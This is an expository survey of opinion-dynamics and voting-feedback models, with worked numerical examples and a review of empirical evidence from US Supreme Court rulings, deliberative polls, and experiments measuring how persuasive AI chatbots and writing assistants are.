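DeGroot averaging makes people forget where they started. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model adds stubbornness, the weight sᵢ that a person keeps on their own starting opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Opinions now usually settle at different values. If Dana, Eli and Fay each have a stubbornness of 0.1, Dana ends at 0.57 and the others at 0.49, so the proposal fails by two votes to one. It fails whenever their shared stubbornness is above 1/16.

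Unequal stubbornness has a much larger effect. If only Dana is stubborn, everyone ends at Dana's starting opinion of 1, however small Dana's stubbornness is. Nothing pulls Eli and Fay back to their own starting opinions, so they keep moving towards Dana. Low stubbornness only slows this down, which matters if the vote takes place before opinions have settled.

### Listening only to people who already agree

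Bounded confidence models assume that people ignore opinions too far from their own. In the version by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, two people meet at random, and if their opinions differ by less than a threshold ε, each moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the gap. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version, everyone adopts the average of all the opinions within their threshold. A high threshold leads to consensus, a lower one to two camps, and a very low one to three or more. *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2022) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated people whose opinions start out spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simulated people reach consensus at a threshold of 0.5 but split at 0.2.

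Pilyugin and Campi (2018), in *A dynamical model of opinion formation in voting processes under bounded confidence*, adapt the idea to a vote between two options, −1 and +1. In each round, voters add to their own opinion a fraction of the average opinion of those within their threshold, with opinions capped at −1 and +1. Like-minded people therefore push one another towards the extremes. Except at unstable equilibria, everyone ends up fully committed to one option.

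In their example, the fraction is 0.1 and 59 of 100 voters initially lean towards −1. The last column extends the example to a society in which everyone listens to everyone.

| Voters | Starting opinion | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.45 | ε above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 28 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 12 | −0.01 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 30 | 0.1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 11 | 0.2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
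| Result | | −1 wins 59–41 | +1 wins 53–47 | −1 wins 100–0 |

The 12 voters near zero decide the first two results. With narrow contact, they hear only one another, and their slight lean towards −1 grows by 10% a round. With wider contact, they also hear the 28 voters at −0.4 and the 41 on the other side. The 12 drift towards −1 for two rounds, but the 28 move away faster and are soon out of range. The 12 then hear only the 41 and follow them to +1.

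Pilyugin and Campi conclude that a strongly connected society can reach the opposite result from a more loosely connected one. The last column shows that more contact doesn't always favour the same side. When everyone hears everyone, the average opinion is −0.18, so all 100 voters move towards −1.

### Copying one person at a time

At each step of the voter model, a randomly chosen person copies the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain that a finite group always reaches consensus eventually. If everyone is in contact with everyone else, an option's chance of winning equals its initial share of supporters. In the club, where three members favour *a* and two favour *b*, an immediate plurality vote elects *a*, but if the members first copy one another until they agree, *b* has a 40% chance of winning.

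The odds change if some people have more contacts than others. *Majority-based Preference Diffusion on Social Networks* (Zehmakan, 2023) proves that when people copy a contact's whole ranking, a ranking's chance of taking over is proportional to its initial holders' total number of contacts. Suppose one of the club's two supporters of *b* is in contact with all four other members, who have no other contacts. These two supporters have 4 + 1 = 5 of the 8 contacts, so *b* has a 62.5% chance of winning, although it started with minority support.

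### Changing rankings pair by pair

People can also adopt part of other people's rankings. *Pairwise Diffusion of Preference Rankings in Social Networks*, by Brill, Elkind and colleagues, models this. A voter swaps two options that are next to each other in their ranking if most of the people they listen to rank them the other way round, and keeps the current order if there is a tie.

If all five club members listen to one another and update one at a time, the two with the ranking bca move to bac and then to abc. Everyone then ranks *a*, the original Condorcet winner, first. The Borda count, which elected *b* before the discussion, now elects *a*. In such fully connected groups, the process always stops, with everyone ranking any Condorcet winner first.

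In other networks, discussion can turn a Condorcet cycle into unanimity. Suppose voter 1 listens only to voter 3, voter 2 only to voter 1, and voter 3 only to voter 2.

| Step | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | abc | cab | bca |
| Voter 1 swaps a and b | bac | cab | bca |
| Voter 1 swaps a and c | bca | cab | bca |
| Voter 3 swaps b and c | bca | cab | cba |
| Voter 1 swaps b and c | cba | cab | cba |
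| Voter 2 swaps a and b | cba | cba | cba |

Everyone now holds a ranking that nobody held at the start, and *c* wins. Brill and colleagues prove that, with up to three options, voters in such a ring can end up agreeing on any ranking that preserves every comparison they all agreed on at the start. In this example, all six rankings are possible, so the winner depends on the order of the conversations.

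Discussion can also remove a Condorcet winner. Suppose three leaders with the rankings abc, cab and bca listen to nobody, and each has two followers who listen only to them. If all six followers start with abc, *a* beats *b* by 8–1 and *c* by 7–2. After the followers adopt their leaders' rankings, each ranking has three voters, and the majorities form a cycle.

Whether the process stops depends on the network and the timing of updates. It always stops if influence never runs in a circle. Zehmakan proved that it also stops if all influence is mutual and voters update one at a time. In a one-way ring, a single dissenting view can keep travelling round, although this eventually ends if there are only two options and voters update in random order. If two people who disagree update at the same time, they can keep swapping views forever.

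Even a process that stops can let a few voters decide the result. Zehmakan shows that in some networks about √n of n voters are enough. Suppose 100 voters consist of ten leaders, who all know one another, and nine followers for each leader, who know only that leader. If all ten leaders rank *x* first, every voter ends up ranking *x* first. Each leader has nine fellow leaders and nine followers, so at most half of a leader's contacts can disagree, which isn't enough to change the leader's mind. In a fully connected group, fixing the result this way would take about half the voters.

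The order in which voters update their preferences can matter as much as the network. In *Opinion Diffusion and Campaigning on Society Graphs*, Faliszewski, Koutecký and colleagues (2020) group voters by ranking and let a whole group join a similar one if that one outnumbers the rest of the group's neighbourhood. In their example with 146 voters, *a* and *c* start with 63 first choices each. Depending only on which groups move first, plurality elects either *c* or *a*, in both cases by 115 votes to 31.

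### Discussion and a shared dimension

Discussion may help people who still disagree to see the options along the same line, such as from cheap to expensive. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in one order where every voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is then a Condorcet winner, and majority cycles are impossible.

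Some ways of following one's friends can break this structure. Suppose a voter has five friends, two with the ranking abc, two with cba and one with bac. All five rankings are single-peaked in the order a, b, c. If the voter combines them with the single transferable vote, b drops out first and c second, so the voter adopts acb. The six rankings are no longer single-peaked in any order. Bredereck, George and colleagues (2022) proved in *Single-Peaked Opinion Updates* that Kemeny's rule always allows the voter to keep a single-peaked ranking, and that updates by this rule eventually stop. The Borda count can break the structure when there are four or more options.

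In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of real discussion with nine deliberative polls on 13 issues. Organizers surveyed a random sample, brought the participants together for a weekend of moderated small-group discussions and questions to experts, and then surveyed them again. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single order of the options. For the cycle abc, bca, cab, this share is 2/3, the lowest possible with three options and no ties.

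| Issues | Average change in the share |
| --- | --- |
| All 13 | +0.101 |
| Ten of low or moderate salience | +0.134 |
| Three of high salience | −0.006 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on how towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Participants who knew more at the end showed larger rises on average. Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues, so participants were not simply converging on the same favourite.

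An experiment within the New Haven poll strengthens the case that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed the local airport first, and most of the rise on revenue sharing came while each half was discussing it. But these were moderated discussions with balanced briefing materials, so ordinary campaigning may not have the same effect. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness and Coherent Aggregation* (Rad and Roy, 2021) also questions whether rational deliberation always improves group preferences.

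Every issue in the polls had a Condorcet winner both before and after discussion, so the polls don't show discussion ending an actual cycle. The evidence that cycles became less likely is indirect. In simulations by List and colleagues, groups whose rankings fit a single order more closely were more likely to have a Condorcet winner.

In the polls, the winner changed on eight of the 13 issues. Before the Australian poll on becoming a republic, 170 of the 330 participants who gave a first choice wanted a directly elected president. Afterwards, 209 of 327 wanted one appointed by parliament. On this issue, the share of rankings that fit a single ordering of the options fell.

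### What election data can establish

Several models reproduce broad patterns in election results. The voter model matches how vote shares varied between counties in US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. A version in which people sometimes change their minds at random fits the results of Lithuanian parliamentary elections in 1992, 2008 and 2012.

Such fits don't show that voters copied one another. The Lithuanian model predicts that vote shares will follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. The same curve would appear if voters didn't influence one another and local conditions made support vary between places in that pattern. Peralta and colleagues say that observational comparisons often can't establish causes, and that these models have limited power to forecast real societies. Researchers have used opinion models to predict the US presidential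 elections of 2020 and 2024, but even a correct prediction in a two-candidate race is little evidence of how voters made up their minds.

Survey data conflict with models that always end in consensus. Starnini and colleagues describe European surveys in which the distribution of opinions stayed very stable from year to year, often with five separate peaks, even though individuals frequently changed their minds. Stubbornness or random changes of mind can keep a model from reaching consensus, but so can many other assumptions. Bounded confidence, the assumption that people are influenced only by opinions close to their own, has some laboratory support, although in one experiment the distance between two opinions had no significant effect on how people responded.

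Surveys that follow the same people over time could help separate these explanations, but they rarely record whom participants talk to. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether two neighbours changed their votes because they talked to each other or because a factory closure affected them both.

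## How the result of a vote changes later opinions

People often keep discussing an issue after a vote, when they know which side won. Those who lost may move towards the winning position or become more committed to their own. A model that links a vote to the next discussion needs an assumption about how they react, and that assumption largely determines the group's eventual opinions in the model.

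### Losers who refuse to move

*Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of discussions that each end in a vote. Each discussion follows the Friedkin–Johnsen model of averaging with stubbornness and starts from the final opinions of the previous one. The result of each vote is the median of the final opinions. Anyone whose opinion is further from the result than a tolerance, τ, refuses to move in the next discussion (a stubbornness of 1), while everyone else compromises (a stubbornness below 1). For the first discussion, the median of the starting opinions serves as the previous result.

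In their example, five people all listen to one another equally. One starts at 1, the other four start at 0, and anyone who compromises has a stubbornness of 0.1. With equal attention, each person ends a discussion at

new opinion = θ × old opinion + (1 − θ) × z

where θ is the person's stubbornness in that round and z is the average of all five old opinions, weighted by stubbornness.

The first median is 0, so the four compromise and the dissenter refuses. The dissenter has weight 1 and the others have 0.1 each, so z = 1/1.4 = 5/7. The four move to 0.9 × 5/7 = 9/14, or about 0.64, while the dissenter stays at 1. The new median is 9/14, which is 5/14 (about 0.36) from the dissenter. If τ is at least that large, everyone compromises from then on. All five now have the same weight, so z is the plain average, (1 + 4 × 9/14)/5 = 5/7, and the group settles there. If everyone had kept a stubbornness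 of 0.1 from the start, the group would have settled at 1/5.

A less tolerant dissenter does even better. With τ = 0.2, a gap of 0.36 is still too large, so the dissenter refuses a second time. Then z = (1 + 0.4 × 9/14)/1.4 = 0.898, and the other four move to 0.872. The gap falls to 0.128, so everyone compromises and the group ends near 0.90.

| Tolerance τ | Rounds in which the dissenter refuses | Where the group settles |
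| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.36 to 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.13 to 0.36 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 to 0.13 | 3 | 0.96 |

A majority's size does little to stop a lone dissenter from moving it. The dissenter starts to compromise only once the united majority has come within τ of the dissenter's position, so the group always ends within τ of where the dissenter began. In a group of 101 with τ = 0.5, the dissenter moves the other hundred from 0 to 0.54 by refusing to compromise nine times.

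This seems too strong as a description of most groups, because it depends on the winners staying open, in every round, to the views of somebody who never changes their mind. The attention shares are fixed, so the hundred can't start ignoring the dissenter, as people in a bounded confidence model would. In the earlier social choice MDP, the immovable voter's influence came from a planner, but here it comes from the other voters' attention.

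The outcome reverses if the winners refuse to move and the loser compromises. In that case z = 0.1/4.1 = 0.024, and the dissenter's opinion falls from 1 to 0.12 in the first discussion. With τ = 0.2, all five people now count as winners, so nobody moves again. The same five people therefore end near 0.9 or near 0, depending only on which side refuses to move after the vote.

### Agreement and deadlock

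Wang and colleagues prove three theorems. All three assume a fixed network in which everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through other people, and compromisers whose stubbornness is strictly between 0 and 1.

The first is that opinions always converge, for any tolerance, though not necessarily to agreement. If they don't reach agreement, at least one person on each side of the median refuses forever, and everyone else settles somewhere between the extremes.

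The second gives a sufficient condition for agreement. If τ is at least half the distance between the two most extreme starting opinions, the group reaches consensus, and disagreement shrinks exponentially. The median is then within τ of at least one extreme, so everyone on that side of it compromises. The condition is not necessary, since it requires τ ≥ 0.5 in the five-person example, where the group also agrees at τ = 0.2.

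No lower threshold would work for every group. Suppose two people start at 0 and two at 1, with τ = 0.4. The median is 0.5, all four are too far from it, and nobody ever moves. If a fifth person joins at 0, the median drops to 0. The three people at 0 compromise and move to 0.78, while the two at 1 refuse. Everyone then compromises, and the group settles at 0.87. An extra supporter for 0 has moved the result from 0.5 to 0.87, because winning the first vote made that side willing to give way. A voting rule that behaved like this would violate any reasonable form of monotonicity. Here the median itself is monotonic, and the perverse effect comes entirely from the voters' reactions.

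The third theorem adds three conditions under which people who have started to compromise will keep doing so: everyone listens to everyone equally, τ meets the threshold in the second theorem, and the compromisers' levels of stubbornness are not too different. The highest level can be at most halfway between the lowest and 1, so if the lowest is 0.1, the highest can be at most 0.55.

Otherwise, one member's stubbornness can change where the group ends up. Suppose three members of a group of seven start at 1 and four at 0, with τ = 0.5. Everyone compromises with a stubbornness of 0.1 except one of the four at 0, who has 0.9. In the first discussion, three of the four move to 0.64, but the stubborn member reaches only 0.07. The median is now 0.64, so the stubborn member is an outlier and refuses to move, while the three at 1 begin to compromise. The group ends at about 0.09. If the stubborn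 member had also had a stubbornness of 0.1, the group would have ended at 0.88.

The theorems describe the model but don't test its assumption about losers. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have applied models of chains of discussions, without the voting feedback, to the climate negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement. The assumption fits such negotiations better than elections, because a delegation can refuse to change its position and the others still need its consent.

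### Moving towards the winning policy

The result of a vote can also change people's opinions directly. *Geometric comparisons of electoral rules under feedback* (Mukherjee, 2026) models voters who move part of the way towards the winning policy after each election. If everyone moves the same fraction, η, of the distance, the gap between any two voters is multiplied by 1 − η whichever policy wins, so the voting rule affects where voters converge but not how fast. With η = 0.1, ten elections reduce the variance of voters' positions by 88%.

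The rule matters more if voters farther from the winner move a larger fraction of the way toward it. Mukherjee places two camps at −1 and 1 and has a voter at distance d from the winner move 1/5 + d/10 of the way.

| Winning policy | Left camp moves | Right camp moves | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1, the left camp's favourite | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0, the midpoint | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
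| 1, the right camp's favourite | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |

A planner who wanted only to reduce disagreement would let one camp win outright and would not care which, even if one camp had nine tenths of the voters. The compromise leaves more disagreement. But an outright win reduces disagreement only by changing the losers' opinions, so low disagreement afterwards is poor evidence that the planner treated the losers well.

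Attraction to the winner therefore leads to consensus, at least while it applies to everybody. Mukherjee also simulates a mixture of attraction and backlash. Voters drift slightly towards the average voter, move towards the winning policy if it is within 0.2 of them, and otherwise move away from it. The simulation runs for 16 rounds, with two main camps and a third group between them. When the winning policy was always the one with the smallest distance to its furthest voter, voters nearly always ended more spread out than they began. The main camps started about 0.3 from the middle, so a policy there would have repelled both of them.

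Policies chosen to reduce disagreement in the next round did better, though in about half of those runs opinions also ended more spread out than they began. In the runs with unequal camps, the electorate as a whole became more dispersed, but the centres of the main camps usually ended closer together than at the start, so the electorate was not simply splitting into two blocs.

### Bandwagons

In a bandwagon, people support a party because it is already large. *Effect of Electoral Seat Bias on Political Polarization* (2026) defines a party's appeal to a voter as its size after the last election divided by its distance from the voter, with the distance raised to a power α greater than 1. If α is close to 1, a party with 60% of the seats at distance 0.5 has an appeal of about 1.2, and a party with 40% at distance 0.4 has an appeal of about 1, so the voter chooses the larger party although the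 smaller one is nearer. The model also includes a backlash, in which voters who disapprove strongly enough of the governing party won't vote for it.

Whether a bandwagon keeps growing depends partly on how votes become seats. Suppose there is no backlash, two parties stay at opposite ends of a line, and voters are spread evenly between them. With α close to 1, a party's share of the next vote is about equal to its present share of the seats. Under proportional representation, a 60–40 split would then barely change from one election to the next. If seats are instead proportional to the cube of each party's votes, which exaggerates leads, a party with 60% of the votes gets 77% of the seats, then about 77% of the next votes and 97% of the seats. If α is 2, voters care more about distance, and under proportional representation the 60–40 split shrinks to 55–45 after one election.

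A bandwagon can produce a lasting lead, a runaway victory or a shrinking lead, even though the reaction is in the same direction in all three cases.

### Backlash and alternating majorities

A backlash against the leader pushes the other way, and if it is strong enough, the lead changes hands. Fontanari (2026), in *Negative partisanship drives anti-frontrunner volatility in election dynamics*, models a race between two candidates, A and B. The pressure to support A equals A's current support plus γ times B's current support, so γ measures how strongly people rally against a rival. In the simplest case, once everyone has taken a side, the next poll gives A

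new share = γ/2 + (1 − γ) × old share

Each poll therefore multiplies A's lead over 50% by 1 − γ.

| γ | A's share in successive polls (%) | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | The lead stays |
| 0.5 | 60, 55, 52.5, 51.3 | The lead fades |
| 1.5 | 60, 45, 52.5, 48.8 | Swings that fade |
| 2 | 60, 40, 60, 40 | Permanent swings |
| 2.5 | 60, 35, 72.5, 16.3 | Swings that grow until everyone supports one candidate |

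A moderate backlash leads to balance, and only a strong one makes opinion swing back and forth permanently. The winner then depends on when in the cycle the election is held.

The outcome also depends on how easily people take sides. In one of Fontanari's cases, most people need very little encouragement (γ is 0.2), and any early lead grows until the frontrunner has about 89%. In another case, people are hesitant (γ is 1.8). If three quarters of them start out split unequally between the candidates, support settles into swings between about 91% and 9%. If each candidate starts with only 10%, support falls until everyone abstains.

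Contrarians can also make it unpredictable which option leads. In *Chaotic, staggered and polarized dynamics in opinion forming* (Borghesi and Galam, 2006), people meet in random groups of three and adopt their group's majority opinion, which enlarges the overall lead of the more popular option. A fraction *a* of that option's supporters, the contrarians, then switch to the other option, which reduces the lead.

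With a = 0.05, an option that starts with more than about 56% support rises to a stable 94%. If neither option starts above that level, support stays within 2.5 points of an even split and the lead changes chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start can change which option is ahead later. Once a exceeds 1/9, the stable majorities disappear. Above about 0.301, the chaos disappears too, and the options alternate in the lead. At a = 0.4, support for each swings between about 61% and 39%.

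Borghesi and Galam connect the near-ties to the American election of 2000 and the German election of 2005, and the stable majorities to the French presidential election of 2002, which the winner took with about 80%. They acknowledge that they can't predict which pattern an election will follow. Because their model allows both near-ties and landslides, the fact that both have occurred is only weak evidence for it.

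In both models, people react to the state of the race during a campaign, not to the outcome of an election. The equations would be the same if each step were an election, but people might react differently. From a poll, people learn that a candidate they dislike could win, whereas after an election that candidate is in office and they have some experience of the result.

*Dynamical Galam model* (Cheon and Galam, 2018) combines the hardening of losers with a softening of winners. People again meet in threes and adopt the local majority's view, except for "inflexibles", who never change sides in a discussion. The number of inflexibles a side has in a group is multiplied by 1 + f on average if that side loses there, and by 1 − g if it wins. New inflexibles can also appear on a losing side that has none.

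Without such newcomers, the balance point is easy to find. If a share p of people support the majority, an inflexible from the minority has probability p² of meeting two majority supporters and so losing. Growth and decline cancel when f × p² = g × (1 − p²), which gives p = √(g/(f + g)). If f and g are equal, about 71% of people support the majority.

The group doesn't always stay near that balance. With f = 0.1, it settles into a lasting majority of about two to one if winners soften quickly, but the two sides alternate in power if winners soften slowly. One plausible reason for the alternation is that a hard core formed in opposition survives long enough to carry its side well past 50%, and then the new losers begin to harden.

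Losing makes people more determined here, as it does in Wang and colleagues' model, but that model usually ends in agreement or deadlock. Much of the difference comes from how the models represent opinions. In Wang and colleagues' model, opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 1, so the majority can move most of the way towards a holdout, who then relents. Here, people can only support one side or the other, so they cannot compromise, and the losers stay determined until they win.

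### Parties, candidates and governments

*Candidate Voter Dynamics* (Borgers, Dragovic and Kirshtein, 2025) models two candidates who keep adjusting their positions to gain votes while voters move towards other voters with similar opinions. The candidates do not influence voters' opinions in this model, and Borgers and colleagues leave that influence to future work.

The chance that people vote for their nearer candidate falls with their distance from that candidate, at a rate that depends on a loyalty parameter. At a distance of 1, the chance is 61% with a loyalty of 1 and 14% with a loyalty of 0.5. In the simulations, the candidates converge when voters are highly loyal, since neither loses many supporters by moving to the centre. When voters are less loyal, the candidates approach each other and then turn back as the electorate splits into clusters. A slight change in a parameter can make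 the candidates' final positions jump, so even a good estimate of voters' loyalty might not be enough to predict them.

In *A modified Hegselmann–Krause model for interacting voters and political parties* (Cahill and Gottwald, 2024), voters move towards nearby voters and parties, while parties move towards nearby voters and away from parties that are too close. In one simulation, 1,000 voters start evenly spread on a scale from 0 to 1, with parties at 0.25 and 0.75, and most of them gather into a loyal base around each party. Such bases can last a long time, but depending on the strength of these attractions and repulsions, they can eventually collapse into a single cluster containing all the voters and parties. Enough random change in voters' opinions prevents this unanimity, which Cahill and Gottwald call unrealistic.

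Neither model includes a reaction to losing. In Cahill and Gottwald's, a party with 51% of the voters attracts people exactly as strongly as one with 49%, and taking office has no effect. The models describe how parties and voters influence each other between elections, and including the effect of the result would require a separate assumption.

A government's record could link the result of a vote to later opinions. Caruso and Castorina, in *Opinion dynamics and decision of vote in bipolar political systems*, assume that 41% of voters always support the left, 41% always support the right, and the other 18% are swing voters who can be persuaded. The model multiplies the left's influence on swing voters by 1 + δ and the right's by 1 − δ, where δ depends on who governs and whether people are satisfied. When the left governs, δ is positive if people are satisfied, so swing voters listen more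 to the left, and negative if they are dissatisfied, so swing voters listen more to the opposition. The same model can therefore produce either continuity or alternation in government.

Caruso and Castorina fit δ and a second number, which controls how many people vote for third parties, separately to each Italian election from 1994 to 2004 and each German one from 1987 to 2002. These fits don't test the model, because it has two adjustable numbers and each election supplies only two independent figures, since the vote shares of the left, the right and the others add up to 100%. Some of the fitted values are also hard to interpret. For Germany in 1990, δ is about −2.2, which makes the left's influence negative, although Caruso and Castorina introduce satisfaction as a number between 0 and 1.

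The feedback is also incomplete, because the last election's result doesn't determine δ. The model would need a rule for how satisfaction changes once a side takes office. If δ fell steadily under a left-wing government and rose under a right-wing one, power would tend to alternate. If swing voters became more satisfied with whoever was in office, the first winner could stay in power indefinitely.

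## Measuring how decisions and AI output change preferences

In models, election results differ greatly depending on whether losers then hold their views more firmly or move towards the winners' view, and only data on real people can show which assumption is more accurate. Some of the best evidence comes from US Supreme Court rulings, because the whole country learns the result on the same day. But the public doesn't vote on these rulings, and people may react differently to a result they helped decide.

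### Rulings on marriage and abortion

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July. After the ruling, the respondents' estimates of other Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose, but their own views did not change. A separate data set showed the same pattern.

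Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment in which more than 1,600 people read an article about the upcoming case, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Different versions of the article gave different forecasts of the result. Reading that a favourable ruling was likely raised both perceived support and people's own support. The panel results may have differed because many participants already expected the ruling by June, so some may have changed their minds before it arrived.

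An unchanged average can hide changes in opposite directions. Perrin, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Effects of the US Supreme Court’s Same-Sex Marriage Decision*, surveyed separate groups of people before the ruling, after it and a year later. Overall support for gay rights stayed about the same, but conservatives became less supportive. The three surveys covered only 407 people, about 136 in each. The margin of error for a change between two surveys is therefore roughly 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), so a moderate change could easily go unnoticed.

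A much larger study, *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu and colleagues, 2019), did find changes in personal attitudes. It used about a million responses collected over 12 years by Project Implicit, a website where volunteers report their attitudes and take a timed sorting test meant to detect less deliberate ones. States legalized same-sex marriage at different times from 2004 on, and the study compared attitudes in each state before and after. Anti-gay bias was already falling, and after legalization it fell about twice as fast. But in the 15 states that never legalized same-sex marriage themselves, bias rose after the federal ruling legalized it nationwide.

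This looks like conversion where people's own state made the decision and backlash where outsiders imposed it. But states chose when to legalize, and those where attitudes were about to improve faster may have been more likely to legalize. Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, acknowledges in McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019) that the effect may run both ways. The federal ruling reached all 15 states on the same day, so the apparent backlash could also reflect another event that summer that affected those states in particular.

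The decline did not last either. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) extended the website's data to 2024. If the trend from 2007 to 2020 had continued, anti-gay bias on the timed test would have fallen by another 44% between 2021 and 2024. It rose by 9% instead, although same-sex marriage remained legal. Bias rose by 17% among conservatives, while liberals stayed close to neutral. A transition model fitted to the earlier data would have predicted the wrong direction. Even so, 96% of the monthly averages fell within the forecast's 95% interval, because the interval was so wide.

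The US Supreme Court's 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion went against majority opinion, which helps to separate the Court's influence from that of the public reaction. Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, followed a panel and surveyed fresh samples. After the ruling, panel members' estimates of other Americans' support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points, away from the Court's position. Clark and colleagues attribute this to extensive coverage of opposition to the ruling. Panel members' own support did not change significantly, though personal support rose by 2.6 points in the fresh samples. Opinions of the Court changed much more. Over the whole period, its perceived legitimacy fell by 11.3 points among Democrats in the panel and rose by 7.8 among Republicans.

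Clark and colleagues first asked about personal views and perceived support after a draft of the ruling leaked in May, so these figures miss any change the leak caused. The team's own article in Behavioral Scientist, *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, reports that personal opinions didn't change after the leak either.

After the abortion ruling, people's beliefs about what others thought seem to have depended more on how the public reacted than on which side won. A transition model would therefore need to include the public reaction, or at least predict it, as well as the winner.

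### Persuasive chatbots and slanted assistants

Researchers can assign people at random to talk with an AI, which they can't do with a Supreme Court ruling. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations, some with AI systems and some with human persuaders. In the first study, one conversation with an AI moved people's agreement with a policy by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, while elite debaters moved it by 8.3 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

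Some of these effects fade much faster than others. In the same research, the AI's effect had dropped to 1.9 points, about 15% of its original size, by a follow-up survey. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In a study of about 50 people, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the effect on moral judgments was no smaller after two weeks than on the first day. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which a short dialogue reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effects lasted at least two months.

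An AI system can also influence people while helping them with something else. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed what its users wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to choose which arguments and examples to suggest.

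In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views during everyday use. They built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

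| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a yes/no vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The hidden persuasion did little partly because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect among them was 0.034/0.6 = 0.057 SD, which is still small.

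The same chatbot was more persuasive when people had a reason to discuss the subject. Earlier in the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk with it about social media. A version that favoured social media moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with a balanced one, and the difference was still 0.101 SD three weeks later.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing for a single policy, but it applies less easily to an AI system's general style or values, which users may encounter in every conversation. These experiments also measured opinions about policies and moral questions, not the preferences between AI outputs that are needed to model repeated retraining. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human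 Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one number to set how far users' tastes move towards the AI model's average output each round, and none of these experiments estimates that number.

Changes in attitude may not predict changes in behaviour, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that most changed behaviour, such as signing a petition. A planner who needs to predict votes therefore can't simply use survey answers about attitudes instead.

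### When noise looks like conversion

People sometimes give different answers to the same question even when nothing has happened to change their minds. In *On the stability of moral preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They did so more often in cases they found difficult.

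This kind of noise can look like the effect of a decision. Suppose that in a club of 100 members, 60 prefer *a* and 40 prefer *b*. The club surveys its members, *a* wins a vote, and the club surveys them again. Nobody changes their mind, but each member has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer on each survey. The average results are as follows.

| First answer | Members | Different answer the second time | Apparent chance of switching |
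| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | 58 | 9 | 16% |
| *b* | 42 | 9 | 21% |

The true chance of switching is zero for both sides, but many members appear to have switched, and the losing side appears more likely to have done so than the winning side. The minority seems easier to persuade only because a larger share of the people who said *b* had given a wrong answer the first time.

The club's averages are more reliable, since both surveys show 58 supporters of *a*. A study can therefore measure an average shift quite well but provide little information about individual transitions. When each survey covers different people, averages may also shift because the mix of respondents changes. Charlesworth and colleagues dealt with this by weighting every month's respondents to the same mix of age, sex, race, education and politics. They also checked first-time test takers and looked for change within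 generations as well as between them.

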